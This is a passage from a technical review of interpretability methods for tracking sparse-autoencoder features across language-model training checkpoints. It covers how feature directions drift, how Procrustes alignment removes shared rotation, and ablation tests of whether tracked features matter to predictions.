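Random weights give "students" and "teachers" unrelated vectors, so a model has to learn a feature that treats them as one class, but it can have a feature for "students" alone without any training. Token-level features would therefore outnumber abstract ones at the start. Suppose a dictionary for step 0 has 50 token-level features, no abstract ones and 50 that fire on no clear pattern. If training turned the unclear features into both kinds at the same rate, there would be 60 token-level and 10 abstract features at one checkpoint, and 70 and 20 at a later one. The model would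 seem to learn tokens before concepts, even though it learned both at the same rate.

In the pattern that Xu and colleagues call grouping, some features begin as noise and end as token-level features. This change may come from the dictionary rather than from learning in the model. A dictionary with room for only part of the vocabulary leaves many tokens without their own feature at step 0. If one of these tokens gets a feature later, the dictionary may have only changed which tokens it represents, while the model separated that token equally well throughout. Inaba and colleagues found that token-level features were rare in the early checkpoints and became more common later. This is better evidence of learning, but they made no comparison with step 0.

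The view that models learn early to use individual tokens has stronger support. An untrained model cannot choose the right verb form, so the effect of "-ans" and "-ists" on verb agreement at 1 billion tokens must come from training. Ge and colleagues' finding that the model first learns how often tokens occur and follow each other also supports this view. In both cases, the model could already tell the tokens apart and learned how to use them to predict the next one.

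To show that token-level features themselves are learned, a study should first train several SAEs on the step-0 model, with the same settings as for later checkpoints. It can then look for changes that random embeddings cannot explain. For example, it could measure the average similarity between uses of "firm" that mean a company, then subtract the average similarity between those uses and uses that mean "solid". At step 0 the difference should be close to zero, because both senses have the same embedding. The step at which it rises would show when the model begins to distinguish the two senses. The ordinary progress measure misses this change because its score for "firm" is high from the start.

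## Measuring how feature directions move

A feature can keep firing on the same kind of text while its decoder direction changes. Researchers measure this drift with the cosine between the feature's decoder directions at two checkpoints, $d_i^{(s)}$ and $d_i^{(t)}$. The cosine is 1 if the direction has not moved and 0 if it has turned by 90 degrees. But the cosines can also fall because the whole activation space has rotated, with no feature moving relative to the others. A shared rotation may leave the model's computation unchanged, whereas separate movements change how much the features interfere with each other.

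### Shared rotation and relative movement

Take three features whose directions lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 130 degrees. The table compares two possible later checkpoints.

| Feature | Early angle | Later angle, shared turn | Later angle, B turns the other way | Cosine in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 40° | 40° | 0.77 |
| B | 60° | 100° | 20° | 0.77 |
| C | 130° | 170° | 170° | 0.77 |

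After the shared turn of 40 degrees, each cosine has fallen to 0.77, but A and B are still 60 degrees apart and B and C are still 70 degrees apart. If B instead turns 40 degrees the other way, the three cosines are still 0.77 but A and B end up 20 degrees apart, so the cosines alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

A feature can keep the same effect on the output when its direction and the readout rotate together. In case A of the toy model, the plural-noun direction and the readout both rotated by 90 degrees, and the feature's effect did not change.

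With more than two dimensions, a shared rotation can lower some features' cosines more than others. For example, a 40-degree rotation around a vertical axis leaves a vertical feature's cosine at 1, but lowers a horizontal feature's cosine to 0.77 and that of a feature halfway between them to 0.88. Unequal cosines alone therefore don't show that features moved relative to each other.

### Removing the shared rotation

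Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation (or reflection) that best maps one set of vectors onto another. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses it to align a model's activations for other languages with those for English, credits the solution to Schönemann (1966). For two checkpoints, the procedure is:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same tokens and subtract each checkpoint's average activation. Store the results as the rows of two matrices, $X_s$ and $X_t$.
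2. Compute $M = X_s^\top X_t$ and its singular value decomposition, $M = U \Sigma V^\top$.
3. Set $R = U V^\top$.

This $R$ minimises $\lVert X_s R - X_t \rVert_F$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Since a rotation does not change $\lVert X_s \rVert_F$, minimising the error is the same as maximising the trace of $R^\top M$, which equals the trace of $\Sigma Z$ with $Z = V^\top R^\top U$. No entry of the orthogonal matrix $Z$ can exceed 1, so the maximum occurs when $Z$ is the identity, which gives $R = U V^\top$.

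The aligned drift of a feature is then the cosine between $d_i^{(s)} R$ and $d_i^{(t)}$, with the directions written as rows. In the example of the shared turn, alignment would recover the 40-degree rotation and return every cosine to 1. Because $R$ is fitted to activations instead of features, the fit doesn't require matching features and is free of dictionary noise.

One weakness of the method is that it spreads the movement of one feature over the others. If B turns the other way and the three features contribute equally to the activations, the best rotation (leaving out the centring step) is about 16 degrees. A and C then appear to have moved by 24 degrees, although they turned together. If 99 features turn one way and one turns the other, the 99 appear to have moved by less than 1 degree.

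A few extreme activations can also dominate the fit. In layer 5 of Pythia-160M at step 40,000, Stecher and colleagues found that the largest single entry was 624, while the average activation had a length of 41. An activation with an entry that large counts more than 200 times as much as an average one in a sum of squared errors. Rescaling every activation to length one before the fit would prevent this.

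A map more flexible than a rotation will fit better, but it can hide the relative movement between features that a drift study measures. An affine map, for example, can also stretch and shear the space, which can change the angles between features that a rotation would preserve. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared both kinds of map between language models that were each trained on a single language, and found a mean squared error of 0.44 for an affine map and 0.69 for Procrustes.

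*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) applied Procrustes alignment to activations from steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia-70M model. A layer 3 SAE had an explained variance of 0.91 on the checkpoint it was trained on. On the other checkpoint, this fell to −0.86, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. A single rotation of the activations raised it to 0.73.

A shared rotation therefore accounts for much of a dictionary's failure on another checkpoint. However, the error after alignment is about three times the SAE's error at its own checkpoint (27 percent of the variance, compared with 9 percent). Features moving relative to one another could explain the remaining error, but so could changes in length, which a rotation cannot correct, and features that formed or disappeared between the two steps. McCann's test also measures reconstruction, so it does not show how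 far each feature moved beyond the shared rotation.

McCann gives the size of the rotation as $\lVert R - I \rVert_F = 16.81$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. We can convert this to an average cosine for the model's $n = 512$ dimensions:

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,R}{n} = 1 - \frac{\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2}{2n} = 1 - \frac{16.81^2}{1024} \approx 0.72$$

A randomly chosen direction would have an expected cosine of 0.72 with its rotated version, which corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. A completely random rotation has a distance of about 32 and an average cosine of 0. McCann concludes that training covers about half the range of a random rotation, but measured by average cosine it covers only 28 percent.

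This number can also be misleading if the activations do not fill the space. McCann repeated the test on a tiny transformer with 64 dimensions, trained to process sequences of brackets. At the input, the rotation between steps 30,000 and 58,000 had a distance of 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation. Yet the SAE explained at least 90 percent of the variance without any alignment. This is probably because the input consists of nine meaningful tokens and six position dimensions, so the activations fill at most about 15 of the 64 dimensions. The data do not determine $R$ in the other dimensions. A study should therefore measure the rotation only within the subspace that the activations occupy.

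Few studies apply Procrustes alignment to training checkpoints. Sawmya and colleagues used it, but to compare Pythia models of different sizes. The two studies with the most detailed results on feature drift, SAE-Track and the life-history study, report raw cosines.

### Drift after a feature's meaning has settled

Xu and colleagues measured the cosine between each feature's decoder direction at a given checkpoint and its direction in the final SAE of their warm-started chain. Early in training, the cosines varied widely and were mostly low. They then moved towards 1, and individual features typically went through three stages:

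- **Initialization and warmup:** the cosine to the final direction is low or stable.
- **Emergent phase:** it rises rapidly.
- **Convergent phase:** it levels off at a high value.

These stages resemble the ones they found for the features' meanings, but the directions settle later. Xu and colleagues call a feature formed once it has a stable meaning that lasts until the end of training, so a feature that fires on the same token throughout counts as formed from the start. When they plotted the paths of randomly sampled decoder directions, formed features still moved noticeably, and the directions did not fully stabilise until late in training. The overall pattern was similar in the other Pythia sizes and at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 of Pythia-410M.

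They call this result counter-intuitive, but it would occur if the whole activation space rotated and the later layers adjusted to match, because every direction would then drift without any change in meaning. Some of the drift may also reflect changes in meaning that are too fine for their labels. For example, their rules would count the feature for "firm" as formed throughout, even as it becomes specific to companies, and we would expect its direction to move during that change.

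The three-stage shape also needs care, because the cosine to the final direction must reach 1 at the end, and it changes very slowly at small angles. Suppose a direction turns by 90 degrees over the whole of training at a perfectly constant rate:

| Step | Angle to final direction | Cosine to final direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89° | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 84° | 0.11 |
| 40,000 | 65° | 0.43 |
| 80,000 | 40° | 0.77 |
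| 120,000 | 14° | 0.97 |
| 143,000 | 0° | 1.00 |

The cosine is low at first, then rises quickly and seems to level off, although the direction never slows down. In the last 23,000 steps, the direction turns by 14 degrees, but the cosine rises by only 0.03. A plateau in the cosine therefore does not prove that a feature has stopped moving. It would help to also report the angle between the feature's directions at neighbouring checkpoints, divided by the number of steps between them.

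### Firing patterns settle before directions

For each of their persistent carriers, Stecher and colleagues correlated its activations at every checkpoint with those at step 143,000, and computed the cosine similarity between its decoder directions at the same two steps. By step 1,000, the firing patterns were close to their final form, but the directions were still near random and approached their final values over the rest of training.

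They interpret this to mean that in the first 1 percent of training, the data determine which patterns the model represents, and the remaining 99 percent adjusts the directions that express these patterns. The result fits with SAE-Track, where feature directions also kept moving after their meanings had settled.

However, the selection of carriers favours this result, because Stecher and colleagues match features by firing pattern and set no condition on direction. A study that matched features by decoder cosine would instead tend to find stable directions with changing firing patterns. The high correlation between step 1,000 and the end is still partly a finding about the carriers, since a chain of moderate correlations can end in a feature very different from the first.

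It's less clear how far the result applies to features that fire less often than the carriers. The comparison also doesn't separate a shared rotation from relative movement. In McCann's test, the shared rotation alone lowered the average cosine to about 0.72, but that test used a smaller model and started at step 3,000. The shared rotation since step 1,000 could be larger.

In the crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained, most features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to their later ones. But most features form around that step, and a crosscoder can give a feature a direction at checkpoints before the feature exists. A low cosine between that direction and a later one would then show that the feature formed, rather than that an existing feature moved. Drift after a feature forms is more informative, so a study should determine when each feature forms before measuring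 how far it moves.

### How the dictionaries bias the cosine

Independent dictionaries add noise to every direction. Suppose each SAE finds a direction that has a cosine of $q$ with the feature's true direction, and the errors of different SAEs are unrelated. The expected cosine between two checkpoints is then

$$c_{\mathrm{observed}} \approx q_s \, q_t \, c_{\mathrm{true}}.$$

With $q = 0.8$ at both checkpoints, a feature that has not moved has an observed cosine of about 0.64. Comparing independent dictionaries therefore overstates drift, even for correctly matched features.

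Training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint allows a correction. Their cosine for a matched feature, $r_s$, is about $q_s^2$, so

$$c_{\mathrm{true}} \approx \frac{c_{\mathrm{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_s \, r_t}}.$$

If two seeds agree at 0.64 on the early checkpoint and 0.81 on the late one, an observed cosine of 0.45 becomes $0.45/\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.81} = 0.45/0.72 \approx 0.63$. The pairs for $r_s$ and $r_t$ should be matched by firing pattern, because matching them by cosine would select the pairs that agree best.

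*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) follows the same principle in measuring how concept directions rotate from one layer of a model to the next. It splits each concept's examples in half, estimates the direction from each half, and uses the agreement between the two estimates as the noise floor. Stecher and colleagues do not report such a floor for their cosines, but noise alone is unlikely to explain why the early directions looked random. Even with $q = 0.5$ at both checkpoints, a stationary feature would have a cosine of 0.25, far above chance.

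Warm starts have the opposite bias: they understate drift, because a short training run may not move the inherited directions far enough. Xu and colleagues still found large movements, which makes it more likely that the directions in the model changed.

But a warm start can also make drift seem to last longer than it does. Suppose a feature's true direction turns by 20 degrees between checkpoints, and each training run closes 30 percent of the gap between the dictionary's direction and the true one. After many checkpoints, the dictionary's direction will trail the true one by about 47 degrees. If the true direction then stops turning, the dictionary's direction will still turn by 14 degrees at the next checkpoint and 10 degrees at the one after that. Some of the late movement in formed features could come from this delay. Training the last SAE of the chain for longer on the same checkpoint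 would show whether its directions had caught up.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning for images and text, shows how a seed control helps to interpret rotation. It adapts a language model's SAE to the multimodal version of that model and compares each feature's direction before and after. To count as adapted, a feature must, among other conditions, have a cosine between its two directions in the lowest quarter of all features. For PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was 0.881, or an angle of about 28 degrees.

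In the study's seed control, the mean cosine between the two runs was 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees, and 16 percent of features were below 0.9. Training noise could therefore explain why a feature falls just under the cut-off. The evidence is stronger for the ten features that the study found most important for spatial reasoning. Their mean cosine between the two runs was 0.98, but nine of the ten were in the lowest quarter of features by cosine with the original model.

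Both runs began from the same SAE, so 0.93 is too optimistic for the independent dictionaries of the life-history study. The comparison also assumes that fine-tuning does not rotate the whole activation space. This assumption seems reasonable for PaliGemma 2, where the study classified 96 percent of features as preserved, but it does not hold for pretraining, where McCann found such a rotation.

### The transplant test

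After a feature's direction drifts, a later layer might still be able to use the old one. Stecher and colleagues tested this by putting the carriers' step-1,000 decoder directions into the SAEs for the final model. They left the language model's weights unchanged and measured how much its prediction loss rose compared with using the unmodified SAEs. In a separate test, they replaced only the carriers' encoder vectors.

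| Part restored to step 1,000 | Loss increase, Pythia-160M | Loss increase, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | 0.96 nats | 0.61 nats |
| Encoder vectors | 0.58 nats | 0.44 nats |

An increase of 0.96 nats means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 2.6 times lower on average. Restoring the old directions raises the loss slightly more than removing the carriers altogether, which raises it by 0.90 nats for the smaller model and 0.52 for the larger.

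Replacing a carrier's direction with a wrong one can cause a larger error than removing the carrier's contribution. Suppose a carrier fires with strength 3 along $(1, 0)$, and its old direction was $(0, 1)$. Removing its contribution leaves an error of length 3. Restoring the old direction removes the vector $(3, 0)$ and adds $(0, 3)$, for an error of length $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$. For directions of length one, replacement causes a larger error than removal whenever the cosine between the old and new directions is below 0.5.

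The test shows that the final model's later layers depend on the carriers' current directions. They cannot recover the same information from the step-1,000 directions, even though the carriers still fire on the same tokens with the same strength. Adding a feature's early direction would therefore probably fail to influence the final model.

The test does not show that the change in direction caused the model to improve. If the whole model had only rotated after step 1,000, with the features and the later layers turning together, its predictions would not have changed. Restoring the old directions would still raise the loss, because the later layers would no longer match them. Putting the final directions into the step-1,000 model would probably raise its loss too, but that would not mean the early directions were better.

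Stecher and colleagues go further and suggest that the adjustment of directions after step 1,000 accounts for most of the carriers' importance to the model, because replacing the decoder directions with old ones does more harm than replacing the encoder vectors. But the two harms can't be treated as shares of the carriers' importance, since together they exceed the harm from removing the carriers. The replacements also do different kinds of damage. An old decoder direction adds a wrong vector every time the carrier fires, while an old encoder vector may keep the carrier from firing, in which case the TopK rule selects another feature that can repair part of the reconstruction.

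The test also has a clear meaning only for carriers that had appeared by step 1,000. The 14 carriers in Pythia-160M and the 20 in Pythia-410M that appeared later have no early direction to restore.

Three controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first would insert random directions. If the step-1,000 directions still preserve anything useful, they should raise the loss less than random ones do. The second would insert directions for the same carriers from a second SAE for the final model, to measure how much dictionary noise alone raises the loss. The third would rotate the step-1,000 directions by the Procrustes matrix $R$ before inserting them, to test for a shared rotation. If that reduced the 0.96-nat increase in loss to nearly zero, most of the increase would come from the rotation of the whole activation space, and the carriers would have moved little relative to the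 other features.

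## Testing whether tracked features matter to the model

A feature can keep a stable meaning throughout training and still have no influence on the model's predictions. In case B of the toy model, the feature still marked plural nouns but no longer helped to choose the verb. Pythia-6.9B at step 512 was similar: its hidden states encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose verbs at chance level. To find out whether a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and observe the output.

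### How much of an activation the model uses

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between presence and use in seven language models, including three sizes of Pythia, at eight checkpoints and six layers each. They split the activations into components using four matrix factorisations, including singular value decomposition, rather than sparse dictionaries. They then learned how much of each component to keep for a given goal, with a penalty for keeping more, and ran the model on the reduced activations. The table gives medians.

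| Goal | Share of components kept | Reconstruction error, share of variance | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 73.0% | 22% | 0.37 points |
| Keep what a trained linear map can pass to the model's output head | 83.4% | 27% | 0.47 points |
| Preserve the model's own predictions | 6.6% | 96% | 0.80 points |

Keeping 6.6 percent of the components was enough to preserve the predictions, although the reduced activations were almost as far from the originals as the average activation would have been. The explanation that Bernas and colleagues propose is that later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. If an activation changes by a small vector $\Delta$, the predictions change by approximately

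$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top G\, \Delta,$$

where the matrix $G$ describes the sensitivity of the predictions to each direction. An error of length 3 in a direction with sensitivity 0.01 costs only 0.045 nats, while an error of length 0.5 in a direction with sensitivity 4 costs 0.5 nats.

The exact shares depend on the penalty's strength, which was the same for all three goals even though their losses have different scales. Scale is a less likely explanation for the gap between 83.4 and 6.6 percent, because both goals use the KL divergence. The study also analysed only one token per text. If the researchers replaced only that token's activation, later layers could have recovered missing information from the other tokens. The results describe whole sets of components, so they cannot show when any individual feature became useful.

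### The effect of removing one feature

To remove a feature at one checkpoint, a researcher subtracts its contribution $f_i d_i$ from the activation and runs the later layers on the result. This is called an ablation. For verb agreement, Bayazit and colleagues score the model by

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong verb} \mid x) - \log p(\text{right verb} \mid x),$$

so a lower score is better. In this notation, the feature's indirect effect is

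$$\mathrm{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x)$$

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.3, and that without the plural-noun feature both get 0.4. The score rises from $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ to 0, so the indirect effect is 0.69 nats. A negative effect would mean that the feature favoured the wrong verb.

Ablating each of 16,384 features separately would take 16,384 extra runs per sentence. Integrated gradients give an estimate for all features from a few runs. The method evaluates the gradient of the score at $N$ points between zero and the full activations, then multiplies the average by the size of the change:

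$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = -f_i \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{\frac{k}{N} f}$$

Bayazit and colleagues use $N = 10$. Averaging the gradient over several points helps when a feature's influence levels off. For example, if $m = -\tanh(f_i)$ and the feature fires with strength 3, removing it raises $m$ by 0.995. The gradient at full strength alone gives an estimate of 0.03, because the curve is almost flat there, while the ten-point average gives 1.14.

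The estimate can still differ from the effect of actually ablating a feature, because all features shrink together along this path. If either of two features were enough for the model to choose the right verb, removing one would have no effect, but integrated gradients would divide the effect of removing both between them.

The ablations that Bayazit and colleagues used to test the relative decoder norm also check these estimates. They covered the ten features with the largest estimated effects on each task. The correlation averaged about 0.95 and was lowest, at 0.81, for irregular plural subjects in OLMo between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. Because the check uses only ratios, it would not detect estimates that were all double the true values. It also cannot reveal important features that the estimates missed. Bayazit and colleagues report no such check for BLOOM.

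### Dividing an effect among checkpoints

The relative indirect effect is the share of a feature's total effect that falls at each checkpoint:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{(c)} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(c)}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{(c')}|}$$

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.08, dividing each by their sum of 0.20 gives shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. These shares suggest that the feature became useful by the middle checkpoint and remained useful.

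However, a feature with effects ten times as large would have the same shares. Because the formula uses absolute values, so would a feature with effects of 0.02, −0.10 and 0.08, even though it favours the wrong verb at the middle checkpoint.

The shares can also change just because the model becomes more confident. Suppose the score falls from −1 to −4 between two checkpoints, and removing a feature halves it at both. The effects are 0.5 and 2, so 20 percent of the feature's total effect is at the earlier checkpoint and 80 percent at the later one, although the model depends on it equally at both. Reporting the signed effects in nats, along with the model's score at each checkpoint, would avoid these problems.

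Bayazit and colleagues describe setting average effects below 0.1 to zero. If they did this before computing the shares, the example would become 0, 1 and 0, and the feature would seem to matter only at the middle checkpoint. But some published shares are as low as 0.01, which in that case would require an effect of more than 6 nats at another checkpoint. The threshold may therefore have served mainly to select features.

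### Turnover after accuracy levels off

For Pythia and OLMo, Bayazit and colleagues used 3,577 sentence beginnings from BLiMP, such as "The octopi", after which the model has to prefer "have" to "has". For BLOOM, one of their tests used 4,760 English and French examples from CLAMS, another agreement benchmark. They listed the features with the largest effects at each of three checkpoints and grouped them by their shares.

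| | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | BLOOM-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, in tokens | 1B, 4B, 286B | 4B, 33B, 3T | 6B, 55B, 341B |
| Accuracy mostly level from | 4B | 33B | 55B |
| Features listed | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Mainly important at the middle checkpoint | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Important at the middle and last | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Mainly important at the last | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Other patterns | 7 | 7 | 12 |

In all three models, the effects of some of the most important features changed after accuracy had levelled off. One Pythia feature for regular plural nouns had 99 percent of its effect at 4 billion tokens and 1 percent at 286 billion. Another, for plural nouns in technical writing, had its entire effect at the last checkpoint. In OLMo, a feature for commas before parenthetical clauses had its entire effect at 33 billion tokens, while one for plural nouns for countable objects had 29 percent of its effect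 there and 71 percent at the end. Three BLOOM features, including the one for relative pronouns, each had roughly the same effect throughout.

The wider set of features looks more stable. Bayazit and colleagues find that, among the 100 Pythia features with the largest effects, the important ones are mostly shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, although many others cluster at one checkpoint or the other.

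They conclude that the model's internal concepts keep evolving after performance plateaus. Some of this turnover could come from the crosscoder splitting lasting features in two. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a model that already prefers the right verb can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Many of the features that matter mainly at the last checkpoint have no clear connection to agreement. Three of nine in Pythia and five of seven in OLMo either detect line breaks or have no interpretation. In BLOOM, five of six have no interpretation, and the sixth detects punctuation and brackets. A sentence opening such as "The octopi" contains no line break, so a line-break feature must affect the model's choice of verb through activations on other tokens. Removing the feature may disturb the model's general processing of the sentence without removing any information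 about number.

### Comparing singular and plural sentences

Ge and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each sentence with a corrupted version. "The teachers near the desk" becomes "The teacher near the desk", for instance, and the metric is the difference between the scores of the plural and singular verbs. If $x$ is the original sentence and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one, a feature's attribution is

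$$\mathrm{attr}_i = \big(f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

If a plural-noun feature has activations of 3 and 0.5 on the two sentences and the gradient is 0.2, its attribution is (3 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5. A feature that fires equally on both sentences gets an attribution of zero, even if removing it would badly damage the model's performance. In practice, Ge and colleagues average the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

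They applied this method to Pythia-160M, using 1,000 examples for each of three tasks:

- **Subject-verb agreement:** the model has to choose the right verb form.
- **Indirect object identification:** after "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", the model should predict "Anna". The corrupted version changes the second "Ben".
- **Induction:** the model should continue a sequence that has begun to repeat. This task has no natural corrupted version, so the comparison is with features at zero.

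For subject-verb agreement across an intervening phrase, the important features formed in a plausible order, with features for plural nouns appearing before those that recognise the phrase after the noun. Three of the phrase features then each became the largest contributor at a different point in training. One marks the whole phrase, and the other two mark its end, one more accurately than the other. The model therefore seems to have changed its method during training, even though the task stayed the same.

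Ge and colleagues then ranked the features by their average attribution over all checkpoints and ablated them in groups of 1 to 500. Removing only tens of the 98,304 features consistently disrupted performance on all three tasks, while keeping only a similar number preserved it. Eighty features would be less than 0.1 percent of the dictionary, but tens of features can be a substantial part of what is active in a short sentence, because the crosscoders have only roughly 50 to 120 features active per token.

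The ablations show that performance at a checkpoint depends on these features, which is stronger evidence than a feature forming at the same time as a task improves. They don't show that the model needed these features to learn the task. The ranking may also miss features that were important only briefly, because it averages over all checkpoints.

At early checkpoints, the test that keeps only a few features could also give the model information it had not computed itself. Crosscoder activations combine information from all checkpoints, so the feature that marks "desk" as the end of a phrase after a plural noun may fire only because the late models' activations encode this. Adding the feature's contribution to an early activation would then add information from the late models. Repeating the test with an SAE trained on the early checkpoint alone would rule this out.

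### Removing the persistent carriers together

Stecher and colleagues tested whether their persistent carriers, features with stable lineages over most checkpoints, matter to predictions in general. They removed all the carriers at four layers at once and measured the rise in loss relative to a model running on intact SAE reconstructions. They compared the carriers with two groups of about the same size. One was non-persistent features, which were about as broad as the carriers but had shorter lineages. The other was narrow features they call leaves, whose firing patterns don't contain any other feature's. The brackets give 95 percent intervals.

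| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 nats [0.51, 1.26] | 0.52 nats [0.48, 0.56] |
| Non-persistent features | 0.57 nats [0.27, 0.90] | 0.14 nats [0.12, 0.17] |
| Narrow features | −0.01 nats [−0.17, 0.12] | 0.24 nats [0.23, 0.26] |

They interpret the results as evidence that the carriers form a backbone that the model depends on, and they attribute the gap between carriers and non-persistent features to persistence.

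In the smaller model, the evidence for that gap is weak. The two intervals overlap, and if the estimates were independent, the difference of 0.33 nats would have an interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Both estimates come from the same 32 pieces of text, so calculating the difference for each piece might give a narrower interval. The headline 91-fold ratio between carriers and narrow features comes from dividing by an effect indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model, the ratio is about two.

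The evidence that carriers matter more than non-persistent features is stronger in the larger model, and Stecher and colleagues report the same gap with each new dictionary seed. But removing the narrow features in that model did more damage than removing the non-persistent ones, the reverse of the order in Pythia-160M. Breadth therefore does not reliably predict how much a group of features matters, and how important the carriers appear depends on which group they are compared with.

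A fairer comparison would match the groups by how much they contribute to the activations. Removing features that fire strongly should cause more damage, whether or not they are persistent. Bernas and colleagues found that a component's activation energy was closely related to its gradient-based importance, with typical rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.96 in their seven models. The groups in the carrier test are matched by number of features and layer, and the narrow features also by firing rate, but the study does not describe matching them by strength.

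Stecher and colleagues emphasise that ablating features one at a time shows no difference between broad and narrow ones, so the carriers' importance appears only when they are removed together. This could mean that features compensate for each other's loss. It could also follow from simple geometry. Suppose 50 features fire together and each contributes a vector of length 0.1. If the vectors are at right angles, removing all of them causes a squared error of 0.5, the same as the sum of the separate errors. If each pair has a cosine of 0.4, the squared error is

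$$50 \times 0.1^2 + 50 \times 49 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.4 = 10.3,$$

or about 21 times as much. Carriers may well share directions to some extent, because linked pairs in Pythia-410M have a median cosine of about 0.4 in absolute value.

The description of the ablation is also inconsistent. The methods section describes setting the features to zero, while the results section describes replacing them with their average over the batch. Setting frequently firing features to zero also shifts the average activation and could do more damage than replacing them with their average.

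The most serious problem for the idea of a backbone is that the effect seems to come mainly from carriers without clear labels. Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M by how confidently a language model could label them. The 32 with clear labels respond to things such as word endings and discourse markers, and removing them raised the loss by only 0.001 nats, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17. Removing the other 19, which are mainly features for undecodable bytes, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and HTML separators, raised it by 0.91 nats. The interval for that increase runs from 0.06 to 2.55, which suggests that a few of the 32 pieces of text account for much of the effect.

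They argue that this result answers the objection that the carriers merely reflect tokenisation, because the other carriers still meet the definition of persistence. But a feature can meet that definition without affecting the model's predictions. Without the 19 unclear features, the evidence that Pythia-160M depends on its carriers largely disappears. They report no such division for Pythia-410M.

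The test also gives little evidence of how important the carriers were early in training. In Pythia-160M, the damage from removing them grew over training, apart from a dip at step 120,000, so a carrier may have existed at step 1,000 and become important much later. Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not establish how the carriers form.

### What a causal test of an early feature requires

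Showing that an early checkpoint uses a feature requires an intervention at that checkpoint, with a dictionary trained on that checkpoint alone. The researcher should choose the feature on one set of sentences, ablate it on another, and report the signed effect. If the feature marks plural subjects, replacing its activation with the value from a matched singular sentence would disturb the model less than setting it to zero. Adding the feature to singular sentences should make the plural verb more likely. The same interventions on features with similar firing rates and contributions should affect agreement less, and ablating the chosen feature should do little damage to unrelated tasks.

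Testing the stronger claim that the early feature helped the model develop a later ability requires an intervention during training. No study described here suppresses a tracked feature and then continues training. A researcher could resume training three copies of an early checkpoint with the same data order, suppressing the plural-noun feature in one, a matched control feature in another, and nothing in the third.

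Suppose the normal copy reaches 90 percent accuracy on verb agreement at step 2,000, the copy with the suppressed control feature reaches it at step 2,200, and the copy without the plural-noun feature reaches it at step 6,000. This would be good evidence that the plural-noun feature speeds up learning, but also that the model can eventually learn agreement without it. The experiment would need several repetitions to show that the delay exceeds the normal variation between runs.

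Suppressing the feature would be difficult because directions rotate during training. If the researcher blocks only the original direction, the model may represent the same nouns along another direction. The researcher would therefore need to update the blocked direction regularly and use a new dictionary to check that no equivalent feature has formed.

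## Whether lasting features recur in independently trained models

A feature may last through a training run because the training data and architecture would lead any model to learn it, in which case it should also form in models trained from other random seeds. Or it may last because of how that particular model was initialised, in which case a model trained from another seed would have different lasting features.

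### The case for each explanation

The argument for the first explanation is based on how gradient descent works. A feature for line breaks or plural nouns can lower the loss on many tokens in every batch, so the updates push the model towards it from almost any starting point. They continue to reinforce the feature after it has formed, which protects it from later change. Stecher and colleagues suggest that broad features survive because they receive gradients from more contexts.

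The timing of development fits this view. Ge and colleagues found the same onset near step 1,000 in Pythia-160M models with different seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia from new seeds and used simple classifiers to look for linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities. The classifiers began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off around step 10,000, with similar trajectories across seeds. But two models can use different features to encode the same information on the same schedule.

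The alternative explanation draws on evidence that the initial weights leave lasting traces. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), statistical tests could link a model to its initialisation at every checkpoint, and models with different initialisations did not become alike when trained on the same data in the same order. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the initial weights or the data order makes models' outputs distinguishable, although the influence of the initial weights fades during training. Models with such traces could still share features. For example, two models could both have a feature for plural nouns and still be easy to tell apart because the feature has a different direction in each.

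Some carriers are already weakly active at step 0. They may have begun as an accident of one model's random weights that training amplified, or as token-level features, which any random initialisation can provide. Checking whether the same carriers are weakly active at step 0 across several seeds would help to decide between these explanations.

Stecher and colleagues report that 39 percent of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M have a precursor in the random weights at step 0. The share rises to 47 percent of the 43 carriers present at five or more of the six later checkpoints and to 54 percent of the 37 present at all six. Each percentage corresponds to about 20 carriers, so the share rises because the total shrinks. All 20 lasted through every checkpoint, as did the other 17 carriers that existed by step 1,000. Among early carriers, a precursor therefore made no visible difference to persistence.

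### Models with several seeds

Three public suites have several model seeds and intermediate checkpoints.

| Suite | Sizes | Seeds per size | Checkpoints per run |
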